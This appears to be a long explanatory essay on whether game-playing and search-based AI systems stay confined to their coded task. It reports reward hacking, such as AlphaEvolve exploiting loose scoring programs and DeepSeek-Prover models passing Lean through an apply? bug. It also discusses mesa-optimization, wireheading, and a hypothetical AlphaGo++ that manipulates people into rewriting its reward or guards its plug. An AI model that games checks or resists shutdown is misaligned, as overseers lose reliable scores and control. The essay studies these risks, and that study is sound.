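Several features of AlphaZero's published training would keep it from learning to free memory for its search. Each search is fixed at 800 simulations, so the trees are tiny and extra memory would not add simulations. The loss also does not directly reward a wide search, because the policy is trained to match the visit counts and the value to predict the result. At most, the value network could learn to give higher values to positions after which memory happened to become free. That would help little in self-play if both sides search on the same machine, since both would benefit from the freed memory.

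Other designs would let training reward a network for its effects on the host machine's memory. Suppose engineers train with a time limit and no memory cap, let the network decide when to widen the tree, and run the opponent as a separate program on the same computer. If memory ran out, the operating system might shut down the opponent, which would forfeit, as in the tic-tac-toe competition. Even a small benefit would show up over enough games. If results vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the freed memory adds 0.02 points on average, 10,000 games give a standard error of 0.007, about a third of the benefit. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games. The benefit must be tied to something the network can observe or control, and Gwern's caveat applies to this requirement.

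The first reply to Gwern accepted the mechanism but argued that a theorem about goal-directed agents would not lead a programmer to the problem, because it depends on how the program manages its tree and how the operating system manages memory. The reply added that a formal proof about the program's source code might miss the problem too, because memory management happens at a lower level. A programmer who thought about memory could prevent it without any such theorem, by capping the program's memory use or changing how the network controls the tree.

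A memory cap removes the incentive to free memory elsewhere if it counts the whole tree and is low enough that the machine can always supply it, because the search then has no use for the extra memory. But Gwern's story begins with ways to get a cap wrong. Someone else in the discussion worried that people would classify a system as harmless based on an abstraction, such as "tree search", that leaves out the machine.

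Participants also disagreed about what the lack of real examples shows. One argued that such behaviour might take longer to emerge than anyone had let these programs run. Someone replied by asking whether IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do it with more time, and by what mechanism. A fixed search program doesn't seem to have such a mechanism, since more time would only let it search deeper into chess. The behaviour of a system that keeps training, however, can change with every update.

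### Solving a problem and steering the surroundings

The same dispute came up in more general terms under a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, *Two senses of “optimizer”*. An *optimizer₁* solves a formally specified problem, such as a linear program solver finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under given constraints. An *optimizer₂* steers its environment towards some outcome, as people do. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its actions in a table can be an optimizer₂ without running any search, and a linear program solver can run a powerful search without being an optimizer₂.

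Skalse criticizes a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution, including how to use its computing resources. While looking for a plan that meets its criterion in time, the software might find one that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom starts with a strong optimizer₁ and ends with an optimizer₂, without explaining how one becomes the other.

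He anticipates the reply that a computer has no sharp boundary, so an optimizer₁ is simply an optimizer₂ whose target lies inside the machine. In response, he compares a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. He argues that the two differ in kind, and that the first might even be better at solving linear programs.

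Gordon Worley disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that a solver's algorithm exists on paper, but what runs is a physical process that corresponds to it. That process works by changing the matter around it, so Worley counts every optimizer₁ as an optimizer₂ that engineers have kept within bounds. If the bounds fail, the process can have effects beyond the intended computation and still produce the right answer. Skalse replied that one can look at any solver this way, but that this is often misleading, and that people should examine how leaky the separation is in each case.

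Worley is right that the separation depends on engineering. The search with several threads shows this on a small scale, since AlphaZero's algorithm as written doesn't include timing. But his claim about *every* optimizer goes too far. A solver that warms the room is not steering the room's temperature, because it would do the same calculations if the room stayed cold. Another commenter made this point by asking him how a program that looks for a short route through a given graph could be an optimizer₂ at all. The commenter argued that an optimizer₂ has to bring about a particular state systematically, not just change its environment.

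The same commenter then described a case that favours Bostrom. Suppose an optimizer predicts how long each candidate program will take to answer a question, then runs the fastest. That program might be one whose electrical activity sends radio signals to a nearby router, and which uses the connection to buy faster hardware. Nobody programmed the optimizer to affect the world, but it selects for running time, which depends on the world. The commenter's remedy is to estimate speed with a fixed formula, as computer scientists do when they count an algorithm's steps.

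Suppose program X needs 1 billion steps and takes 1.5 seconds, while program Y needs 2 billion steps but finishes in 1 second because it uses so much memory that the operating system shuts down everything else. An optimizer that ranks programs by steps will choose X, but one that ranks them by predicted time will choose Y if its predictions are accurate enough to reflect what the operating system does. AlphaZero's rules engine doesn't model running time, so AlphaZero makes no such comparison when it ranks moves.

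Skalse answered that much depends on the design. A system that contains a search doesn't necessarily give that search access to everything the system knows. He fully agreed with a commenter who described another route, in which training changes a system from outside. Training could start with an optimizer₁ and end with an optimizer₂ without the solver rewriting itself.

### The comparison with side channels

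Computer security offers a precedent for proofs that fail on a physical machine. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Stuart Russell notes that attackers can break provably secure protocols because the proofs treat encryption as a purely digital process. In what security researchers call *side-channel attacks*, an attacker can work out a password from the sound of the keyboard, or learn about an encryption by measuring the voltage on the computer's power line. One defence is to write encryption code that produces the same voltage fluctuations whatever the message.

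Russell compares some assumptions in proofs about AI to the "rigid beam" of structural engineering. No real beam is perfectly rigid, so engineers can use the idealisation only when the forces are small. Proofs about learning systems typically assume that the agent and its environment are separate. Even if such a proof showed that the agent's learning could change its program only in safe ways, the agent might still learn to persuade people to change the program for it.

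The argument that AlphaZero's search is confined to its programmed rules is an idealization, like treating a beam as rigid. It is close to true when the search runs on a single thread for a fixed number of simulations, and less accurate when the search depends on a clock or uses shared memory.

A side-channel attack also needs an attacker. The voltage on a power line carries information whether or not anyone measures it, and it becomes dangerous when somebody who gains from that information looks for it. A chess search contains no attacker. In Gwern's memory shortage, training would have to act as the attacker, by trying many variations and keeping those that happen to benefit from the leak.

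### When an influence becomes an objective

A fact about the machine that affects a result, such as free memory, becomes something like an objective only if the system's behaviour can change the machine and some process selects behaviour based on the results of that change.

| Case | Does the machine affect the result? | Can the system's behaviour change the machine? | Does anything select for the change? |
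|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's training searches | Slightly, through thread timing | Yes, through heat and memory use | No known way |
| AlphaZero's timed matches | Yes, through speed | Yes, through heat and memory use | No, because training doesn't use the matches |
| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | Yes, through crashes | Yes, through distant moves | Yes, evolution keeps winners |
| GenProg's sleeping programs | Yes, through the limit on processor time | Yes, by sleeping | Yes, evolution keeps high scorers |
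| Gwern's thought experiment | Yes, through free memory | Yes, by widening the tree | Only if the network gets credit for it |

Choosing between networks by playing test games can also make the result depend on the host machine. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won 55% of their games. If the test games had been timed, a network that allowed a faster search on the computer used would have had a better chance of adoption. AlphaGo Zero also tuned its search settings automatically. AlphaZero dropped the test and used the same settings for every game.

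Even when the host machine affects a selection process, the process need not produce a preference about the machine. Suppose engineers trained AlphaZero on a slow computer, with 40 milliseconds per move instead of 800 simulations. The value network would learn to predict the outcomes of games between players who don't look far ahead. It might come to prefer quiet positions because neither side could reliably calculate sharp ones. The slow computer would have caused that preference, but the network would still be ranking chess positions, and nothing it did would tend to make the computer faster.

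Engineers could look for the stronger kind of effect by training two copies of a system, one with a strict memory cap and one without, and tracking how much memory each uses during training. If the uncapped copy's use keeps rising, they could fix the number of simulations and see whether the rise stops. If it does, the extra memory probably went to extra search. They could then end the same outside programs at random times, regardless of what the network does, to help show whether the network had learned to cause the shutdowns or was only using whatever memory was available.

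## Faulty rules code and scores measured on real hardware

Even a search that runs on a single thread, with a fixed number of simulations and plenty of memory, can optimize for something its programmers never intended. The code that defines the task may differ from the task they had in mind, or it may compute the score by timing a program on a physical chip, which makes the objective depend on the hardware.

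### Loopholes in scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, looks for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. It keeps a population of programs, and a large language model writes altered versions of the better ones. A scoring program, which the user normally writes, runs and scores each new version, and the high scorers become the basis for the next generation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

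The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. Some scoring programs checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, at only a limited number of points. Others relied on cheap language models, whose answers were sometimes wrong.

The first kind of loophole can arise when a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must never be negative, but the scoring program checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function 0.01 − sin²(10πx) passes because it equals 0.01 at all eleven points, but it falls to −0.99 halfway between them. If negative stretches help the score, variants that dip below zero between the points will survive and multiply, even though no part of the system represents which points are checked.

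*Interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, can close this gap. For x between 0 and 0.1, the sine lies between 0 and 1, so the function lies between −0.99 and 0.01. The lower end is negative, so the scoring program rejects the function. The method can also reject sound functions, because its ranges are often wider than the true ones. For the same values of x, it gives x − x² a range of −0.01 to 0.1, although that function is never negative there. Rewriting it as x(1 − x) gives a range of 0 to 0.1, which passes.

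Exact arithmetic removes the need for a rounding tolerance, which a search can exploit. If a problem asks for points with certain equal distances and the scoring program accepts differences of up to a billionth, a search can place all the points within a billionth of each other, so that every distance counts as equal. With whole-number coordinates, distinct points are at least 1 apart, and the program can compare squared distances without rounding.

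Neither method helps if the condition is badly chosen. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search sometimes favored trivial solutions, and that avoiding them required a cleverly designed scoring program. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. It argues that the search can propose anything once the checker is correct.

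A search with a faulty checker can still pass the confinement test. The sine function above gets the same score on every computer, whatever the operator is doing. The ranking depends only on the coded task, which isn't the one the mathematicians meant. A learned world model can pick up such a bug from its training data, but here the bug is in the hand-written code.

### Proofs that Lean never checked

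AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem on finite versions of Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction), and a second AI system derived a proof about the construction's size. To verify the proof, Georgiev and colleagues had a third system, AlphaProof, translate it into Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is about as strict as scoring programs get, but another AI system got it to accept false proofs.

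In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters to write Lean proofs. In the reinforcement learning stage, a proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The models wrote 32 proofs for each problem, and training compared the proofs within each group. If Lean accepts one of the 32, the average reward is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The usual form of the method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the accepted proof gets a weight of about +5.6 and the others about −0.18 each. These weights are the same whether the accepted proof is correct or Lean accepted it because of a bug.

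The larger model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. When the smaller model wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, it unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed. In their April 2025 preprint, Ren and colleagues present this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning. They point to the smaller model's frequent use of Lean's functions for the sizes of sets, and they include two example proofs.

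In Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of those proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial without it. `apply?` is a command for people who are still working on a proof, and it searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current step. If no theorem finishes the step, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder called `sorry` and normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

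*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) summarised the forum's findings. Lean sorts its objects into levels, and the functions for set sizes can move a proof from one level to another. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, combining such a move with `apply?` triggered a bug. Lean didn't report the gap in the proof, record the theorem, or pass the proof to its *kernel*, the small core that does the decisive checking. DeepSeek's test apparently checked only Lean's messages, so it counted a proof as a success when they showed no error, much as the tic-tac-toe competition counted a crash as a win. The bug affected at least three published proofs, including the two Putnam examples.

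Rute had first called this a soundness bug, but withdrew the term after Patrick Massot objected that it refers specifically to a fault in the kernel. The kernel's rules of logic were correct, but DeepSeek's score didn't come from the kernel.

Some later checks could also miss the bug. According to Rute, a program that rechecks every theorem Lean has recorded would not have caught these proofs on its own, because Lean had not recorded their theorems. A command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem would have caught them by returning an error that the theorem didn't exist.

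It is less certain than some accounts imply that the model learned the trick from its reward. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one did not, which would help explain the smaller model's surprising success. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". But Ren and colleagues report that the larger model, trained with the same kind of reward, did not show the distinctive use of set sizes in its proofs. Training can only reinforce a loophole that the model happens to try. Comparing the smaller model's proofs from before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the reward contributed. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that the second version of the DeepSeek paper gives results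 with the bug fixed.

Even with a correct kernel, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the problem was badly translated. When Lean subtracts natural numbers it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who translates a textbook problem without allowing for this can end up with a different theorem from the intended one. A mistake in the assumptions can also make them contradict each other, and any conclusion can then be proved. Rute lists such errors among the things DeepSeek should check for in its own collection of test problems. In a separate discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Thomas Zhu described a wrongly translated problem in another benchmark, miniF2F, whose error DeepSeek's prover had apparently exploited.

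### Lean cases from 2026

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a study of tree search for writing proofs, found a suspicious proof that DeepSeek's smaller model had written for another Putnam problem. It looked like an ordinary proof by induction, but at the hard step it tried several commands and fell back on `apply?`. The proof had passed a server that scans for `sorry`, but listing its assumptions revealed a hidden gap. The study attributes this to the same bug in Lean 4.9.0. However, Rute had expected the command that lists assumptions to report a missing theorem, not a gap, so the two sets of proofs may have got through in slightly different ways.

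Lean's developers had fixed the bug by version 4.20.0. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the Lean community has since released a stricter checker that accepts only a conservative set of assumptions and forbids `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by compiling and running a program.

A discovery from September 2026 shows the reason for that ban. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text according to its definition in Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The researchers used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction Lean accepted a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

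Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out a code-review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so this was not a system chasing a reward. The kernel was not at fault either, and the proof's list of assumptions did show that it relied on the compiler. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. Trail of Bits contrasts its short proof with the 13-million-line formal proof of the same theorem that Anthropic has announced. Few people are likely to read a proof of that length, so confidence in it rests almost entirely on the checker.

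### AlphaTensor's two rewards

In all these cases, the same software gives the same wrong score on any suitable computer. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used a reproducible score in one version of its task and a score measured on a chip in another.

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The textbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. AlphaTensor treats the problem as a single-player game. The state is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the multiplication task. A move picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from each entry of the array. Each move stands for one multiplication in the finished algorithm. When the array contains only zeros, the moves form a correct method.

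*Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes the basic reward, in which the player loses 1 point per move. A player who reaches the move limit before clearing the array also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. Strassen's method therefore scores about −7 and the textbook method about −8. If the limit is 10 and the remaining array needs at most 4 more moves, the score is about −14.

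Computing this takes only arithmetic on the array, so the search is confined under the conditions that applied to AlphaZero. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the known 23-multiplication method for 3-by-3 matrices. AlphaTensor also built on its discoveries for small sizes to improve the best known multiplication counts for more than 70 larger sizes.

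DeepMind then added the measured run time on a particular chip to the reward, using an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2. In simplified form, the total for a method with m multiplications that takes time T is

−m − λT

where λ sets how much speed counts. Suppose methods A and B both use 49 multiplications, so the basic game can't separate them. If A takes 1.00 milliseconds on the graphics processor and B takes 0.95, the timed game prefers B there. If the times are the other way round on the TPU, it prefers A. According to the *Lectures*, the methods AlphaTensor found this way could use as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice and still run significantly faster, because their sequence of operations suited the chip's memory, its computing units and the compiler.

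Both games had the same state and moves, and the array has no entry for memory or temperature. But the second game's ranking fails the confinement test, because a different chip can reverse it. The experiment was meant to capture this dependence on the chip. The timings would also include unwanted effects, such as those of another program running during the measurement, unless the engineers kept the test conditions constant.

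### AlphaDev and the cost of a branch

AlphaDev (2023), also from DeepMind, writes short sorting programs in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor executes. Each move adds one instruction. The state is the program so far, plus the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running it on test inputs. The reward has one term for how well the program sorts the test inputs and another for its speed.

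For programs that sort a fixed number of items, DeepMind used the number of instructions as a stand-in for running time. Programs that handle varying numbers of items contain branches, points where the next instruction depends on the data. A branch takes little time when the processor guesses its direction correctly and much more when it doesn't, so the number of instructions is a poor guide to speed. DeepMind therefore measured how long these programs took to run (their latency). Part of AlphaDev's network also learned to predict this latency, so the processor's behavior influenced the network's weights as well as the final scores.

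For sorting three items, AlphaDev found a program of 17 instructions where the human benchmark had 18, and for five items it found one of 42 instead of 46. But a shorter program isn't always faster. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) compared the 17-instruction program with a simple alternative on 32,768 random test cases. AlphaDev's program took 272,347 nanoseconds, about 4% longer than the alternative's 260,922, even though current compilers turn the alternative into 18 instructions. These figures come from one online run, and another processor or compiler might reverse the result, so a claim that a program is fastest is incomplete unless it names the machine.

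Correctness is easier to check than speed. Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so a checker can try every ordering on a program that only compares and copies. The conditions that affect speed are too numerous to test this way.

Measured running time depends on the state of the machine as well as the program, so the search could find a program that runs faster because the operating system has shut everything else down, as discussed in the last section. AlphaDev is unlikely to find one because its instructions do little more than copy, compare and jump.

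In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each evolved program also has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to search for a mathematical object, and is scored on the best one it finds. The computer's speed can therefore affect which objects the program finds, as it could affect AlphaZero's moves in timed matches. But anyone can check the objects on another computer.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on a string of bits that the user loads. An evolutionary search set the bits for a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 without a clock, the regular signal that normally keeps digital circuits in step. For each candidate, Thompson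 loaded the bits, played the tones and measured the output.

After several thousand generations, the search found a circuit that worked. The circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed some of its cells at a constant value, even though the circuit diagram showed no connection through which those cells could influence the output. They presumably affected their neighbours physically, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Performance also dropped when he loaded the same bits into another part of the chip.

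The search handled only strings of bits, but Thompson measured the score on the chip, so physical effects in the chip could change the score. As with the oscillator, a simulation with idealised parts would have left out the effect that the search exploited.

### Selecting chess engines by timed matches

People can also use real hardware after the search has finished, when they decide which version of a program to keep. Stockfish's developers do this through Fishtest, a public testing system. Volunteers' computers play many fast games between the current engine and a version with a proposed change. A statistical test stops the match once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change. The games are timed, so a change that improves each decision but slows the program can fail.

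Suppose that a change adds 6 rating points when both versions examine the same number of positions, and that doubling an engine's speed adds 70. If the change makes the engine 10% slower on one type of processor, the engine loses about 10.6 points from the slowdown, for a net loss of 4.6. On a newer processor where the slowdown is only 5%, it loses about 5.2 points, for a net gain of 0.8. Which version is kept can therefore depend on which computers the volunteers own. Fishtest adjusts the clock to each computer's measured speed, which removes most of the difference between fast and slow machines but not this effect, because the slowdown varies with the type of processor.

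Each accepted version might still pass the confinement test on its own, because the test holds the program fixed. This process also doesn't give the engine a preference about hardware, since its moves can't change the volunteers' processors. Human programmers propose and review the changes, and they want an engine strong on real computers.

### Where the score is computed

In the first version of AlphaTensor, the score is a function S(*s*) of the game state. In the second, it is S(*s*, *w*), where *w* is the rest of the world, including the chip. The two games have the same state variables, so confinement depends on where the score is computed as well as on what the state contains.

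Engineers who want a confined search to find fast programs could time each of the chip's instructions once, store the times in a table and have the search add up the entries instead of running programs on the chip. A program whose instructions take 1, 1 and 4 units would score 6 on any computer, however busy. The table would still reflect the properties of the timed chip, just as a learned model's weights can reflect the effects of a lagging display. It would also leave out how instructions affect one another, for example through shared memory. AlphaTensor's gains on particular chips came largely from effects of that kind.

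## Whether the trained network can acquire goals beyond the game

AlphaZero's search has a written objective, but nobody wrote one for the network that guides it. The confinement test doesn't examine what the network's weights encode. If training produced a network that runs its own search, the written objective might describe only part of what the system pursues.

### Searches that training produces

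*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Under this definition, AlphaZero's tree search is an optimizer, and so is the training process, which searches through possible weights for those with a low loss.

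Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", if it is itself an optimizer. The training process that found it is the *base optimizer*. The network's *mesa-objective* is whatever its internal search ranks options by. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and training only ensures that pursuing the mesa-objective worked well on the training tasks.

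Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the second agent would navigate just as skilfully to the furniture. They call such a system *pseudo-aligned*. Its abilities carry over to the new maze, but its objective no longer matches the one it was trained on.

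"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) warns particularly about mesa-optimizers whose objectives and search methods would also work in the real world. In its view, existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

Chess is a natural place to look for search inside a trained network. The policy in a system like AlphaZero learns to predict how often a search visits each move, so a network that looked a few moves ahead should have a lower loss than one that judged positions by appearance alone.

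### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. They removed the tree search and studied only the policy network, which computes its move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

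The team started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, leaving about 22,500. In one of them, White must move a knight to g6. A pawn captures it, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A network that chooses the knight move by looking ahead should contain information about the rook move, probably in its activations for h4.

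The first experiment used *activation patching*. The researchers made a small edit to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the full network on the original position, replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Replacing the activations for the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's square, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average.

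A second experiment examined *attention heads*, the components that pass information between squares. One head often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%.

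Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's activations. It identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the higher accuracy did not come from the probe alone.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in hard puzzles that it solves. They provide less evidence about ordinary positions. The experiments also followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

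*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, where the traces grew progressively weaker. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal winning lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activations for the third move of one line often made the network favour the other line, as expected if it compares the two. But Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

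In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network down into simpler features and traced which of them contributed to each candidate move. The network processed the candidates along largely separate, parallel pathways. This may partly reflect its design, since its last stage scores each move from only the two squares involved.

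Leela's network therefore does something close to a search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicit objective by which the network scores the lines. None of these studies identifies one, so it remains open whether the network is a mesa-optimizer.

### Winning moves that the network discards

Leela's network can find a winning move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. About 87% of these involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The tests Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions.

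The late layers favoured safer play, such as protecting the king. When the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether Leela's training targets favored this caution. They ran the search that produces those targets on the same puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. So the network was departing from its training objective, in positions that had most likely never come up during training.

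This pattern resembles the red doors example. Safe moves and good moves coincided in most of the training games, and the network's preference for safety carried over to positions where they differ. Sandmann and colleagues describe this preference as a learned prior, and it doesn't require a mesa-objective. But the network does prefer something other than what its loss rewards, although that preference is still about chess positions.

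The tree search can correct such mistakes. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, a queen move gives checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, with an exploration constant of 1.25, a search that valued the pawn capture at 0.9 would try the queen move after about ten simulations. The rules engine would then return +1, the score for a win.

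### Why the network's preferences should concern chess

The strongest reason to expect a chess network's preferences to concern only the game is that its training contains nothing else. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives twelve grids showing where each kind of piece stands, plus a few values for facts such as castling rights. A feature that represented the operator would lower the loss only if it helped predict the search's visit counts or the result of the game.

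Training doesn't remove every useless feature, but even a useless feature can't come to represent the operator if nothing in the data varies with what the operator does. The data could vary with the operator's actions only through accidents, such as memory shortages and crashes that can change who wins a game.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on a discussion forum, similarly argues that any neurons used to model the real world would be wasted because they wouldn't be used to consider valid moves. A commenter adds that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, models only the board and the possible moves, and cites an estimate that it has 8.2 million weights, probably too few to hold a complex picture of the world. The size argument is weak, since Leela's network has 109 million weights and engineers can build larger ones, but the argument from the data doesn't depend on size.

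The experiments on Leela tested for chess moves and chess concepts, so they can't show that the network holds nothing else. That would require a different kind of search through its activations.

### How a chess goal would extend beyond the board

The forum post argues that even if the network has something like the goal of winning, training doesn't determine what that goal would mean outside legal chess moves. Many different utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only choices are legal moves, but only a few of them still do in the real world, and training has no mechanism for selecting those few.

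The rules of chess, for example, don't say what a game is worth if someone unplugs the computer halfway through. Suppose White's expected score in the current position is 0.9. Three functions could agree on the score of every finished game but treat an interrupted game differently:

- If an interrupted game counts as 0, unplugging the computer costs White 0.9.
- If it counts as the expected score at that moment, unplugging costs nothing.
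- If it counts as a win, unplugging gains 0.1.

A robot with the first function would have a reason to guard its plug, as Omohundro expected. A robot with the second would be indifferent to being unplugged, and one with the third would have a reason to unplug itself. If no training game is ever interrupted, all three functions fit the training data equally well. They also rank the legal moves identically, because no legal move changes the chance of an interruption.

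The post also cites as evidence things that chess programs don't do, such as seeking out more games or baiting weaker opponents into mistakes. The lack of game-seeking shows little, because a chess program has no action that would start another game. But a program could set traps with legal moves, so its failure to bait opponents is better evidence. Stuart Russell makes a similar point in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. When AlphaGo's search finds that the opponent can force a win, it picks moves more or less at random instead of trying the trickiest one, because it assumes the opponent will play perfectly. He therefore considers it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning.

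The post criticised *The Problem*, a text on the dangers of advanced AI. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with those dangers, had worked on the text and replied to the post. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimization, and attributed the safety of such programs to their small number of possible outputs. The staff member said *The Problem* uses chess only to show that machines can surpass people at a cognitive task and pursue one goal over a long game.

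The post's argument undermines the inference that a chess program would fight for wins in the real world because it is skilled at chess, but it doesn't show that the program's goal would be harmless if it extended beyond the game. If someone connected the network to cameras and a robot arm, what it pursued there would depend on features of training that nobody had chosen. Counting the possible functions doesn't settle the matter either, because training isn't equally likely to produce each one. It may be more likely to produce simple ones, and "win, whatever it takes" is fairly simple.

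### Russell's AlphaGo++

Russell argues in his book that the boundary around the board would not last. He asks whether AlphaGo could learn to *wirehead*, or stimulate its own reward signal directly, as rats did in 1950s experiments by pressing a lever connected to their brains. AlphaGo can earn its +1 only by winning a simulated game, so wireheading seems impossible. Russell attributes this apparent impossibility to AlphaGo's limited intelligence and to a separation between the program and its surroundings that he calls "enforced and artificial".

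AlphaGo's model contains 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone, and its only actions are to place stones. It contains nothing about the computer, the code that decides who has won, or the fact that its training opponent is a version of itself.

Russell then imagines AlphaGo++, designed more like one would expect a human-level system to be. It would conclude that the world extends beyond the board, because the board alone would leave too much unexplained, such as what produces its own decisions and where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would learn how its computer and code work and infer that other beings must exist. It would test whether these beings could interpret patterns of stones. Eventually it would communicate with them and persuade them to reprogram its reward so that it always received +1.

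The argument depends on a drive to explain things, hypotheses about more than the board, and useful experiments. AlphaGo's training provides very little of this.

Training penalises wrong forecasts, which is a weak form of a drive to explain. But the network forecasts only results and moves, and in self-play it already helps to choose both sides' moves, so what remains unexplained is mostly chance. Programs of this kind pick some of their training moves at random. A network that could reconstruct the random-number generator from earlier moves would therefore predict results better, and would have learned something about the program that runs it. In practice this seems hopeless, because the moves contain so little information about the generator.

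Training gives AlphaGo no hypotheses about anything beyond the board. With the same seeds and the same order of calculations, its training games would be identical in any building and under any owner. Russell compares AlphaGo++ to human beings, who gradually came to understand the cosmos, but people receive light from the stars and would see something different if the stars were different.

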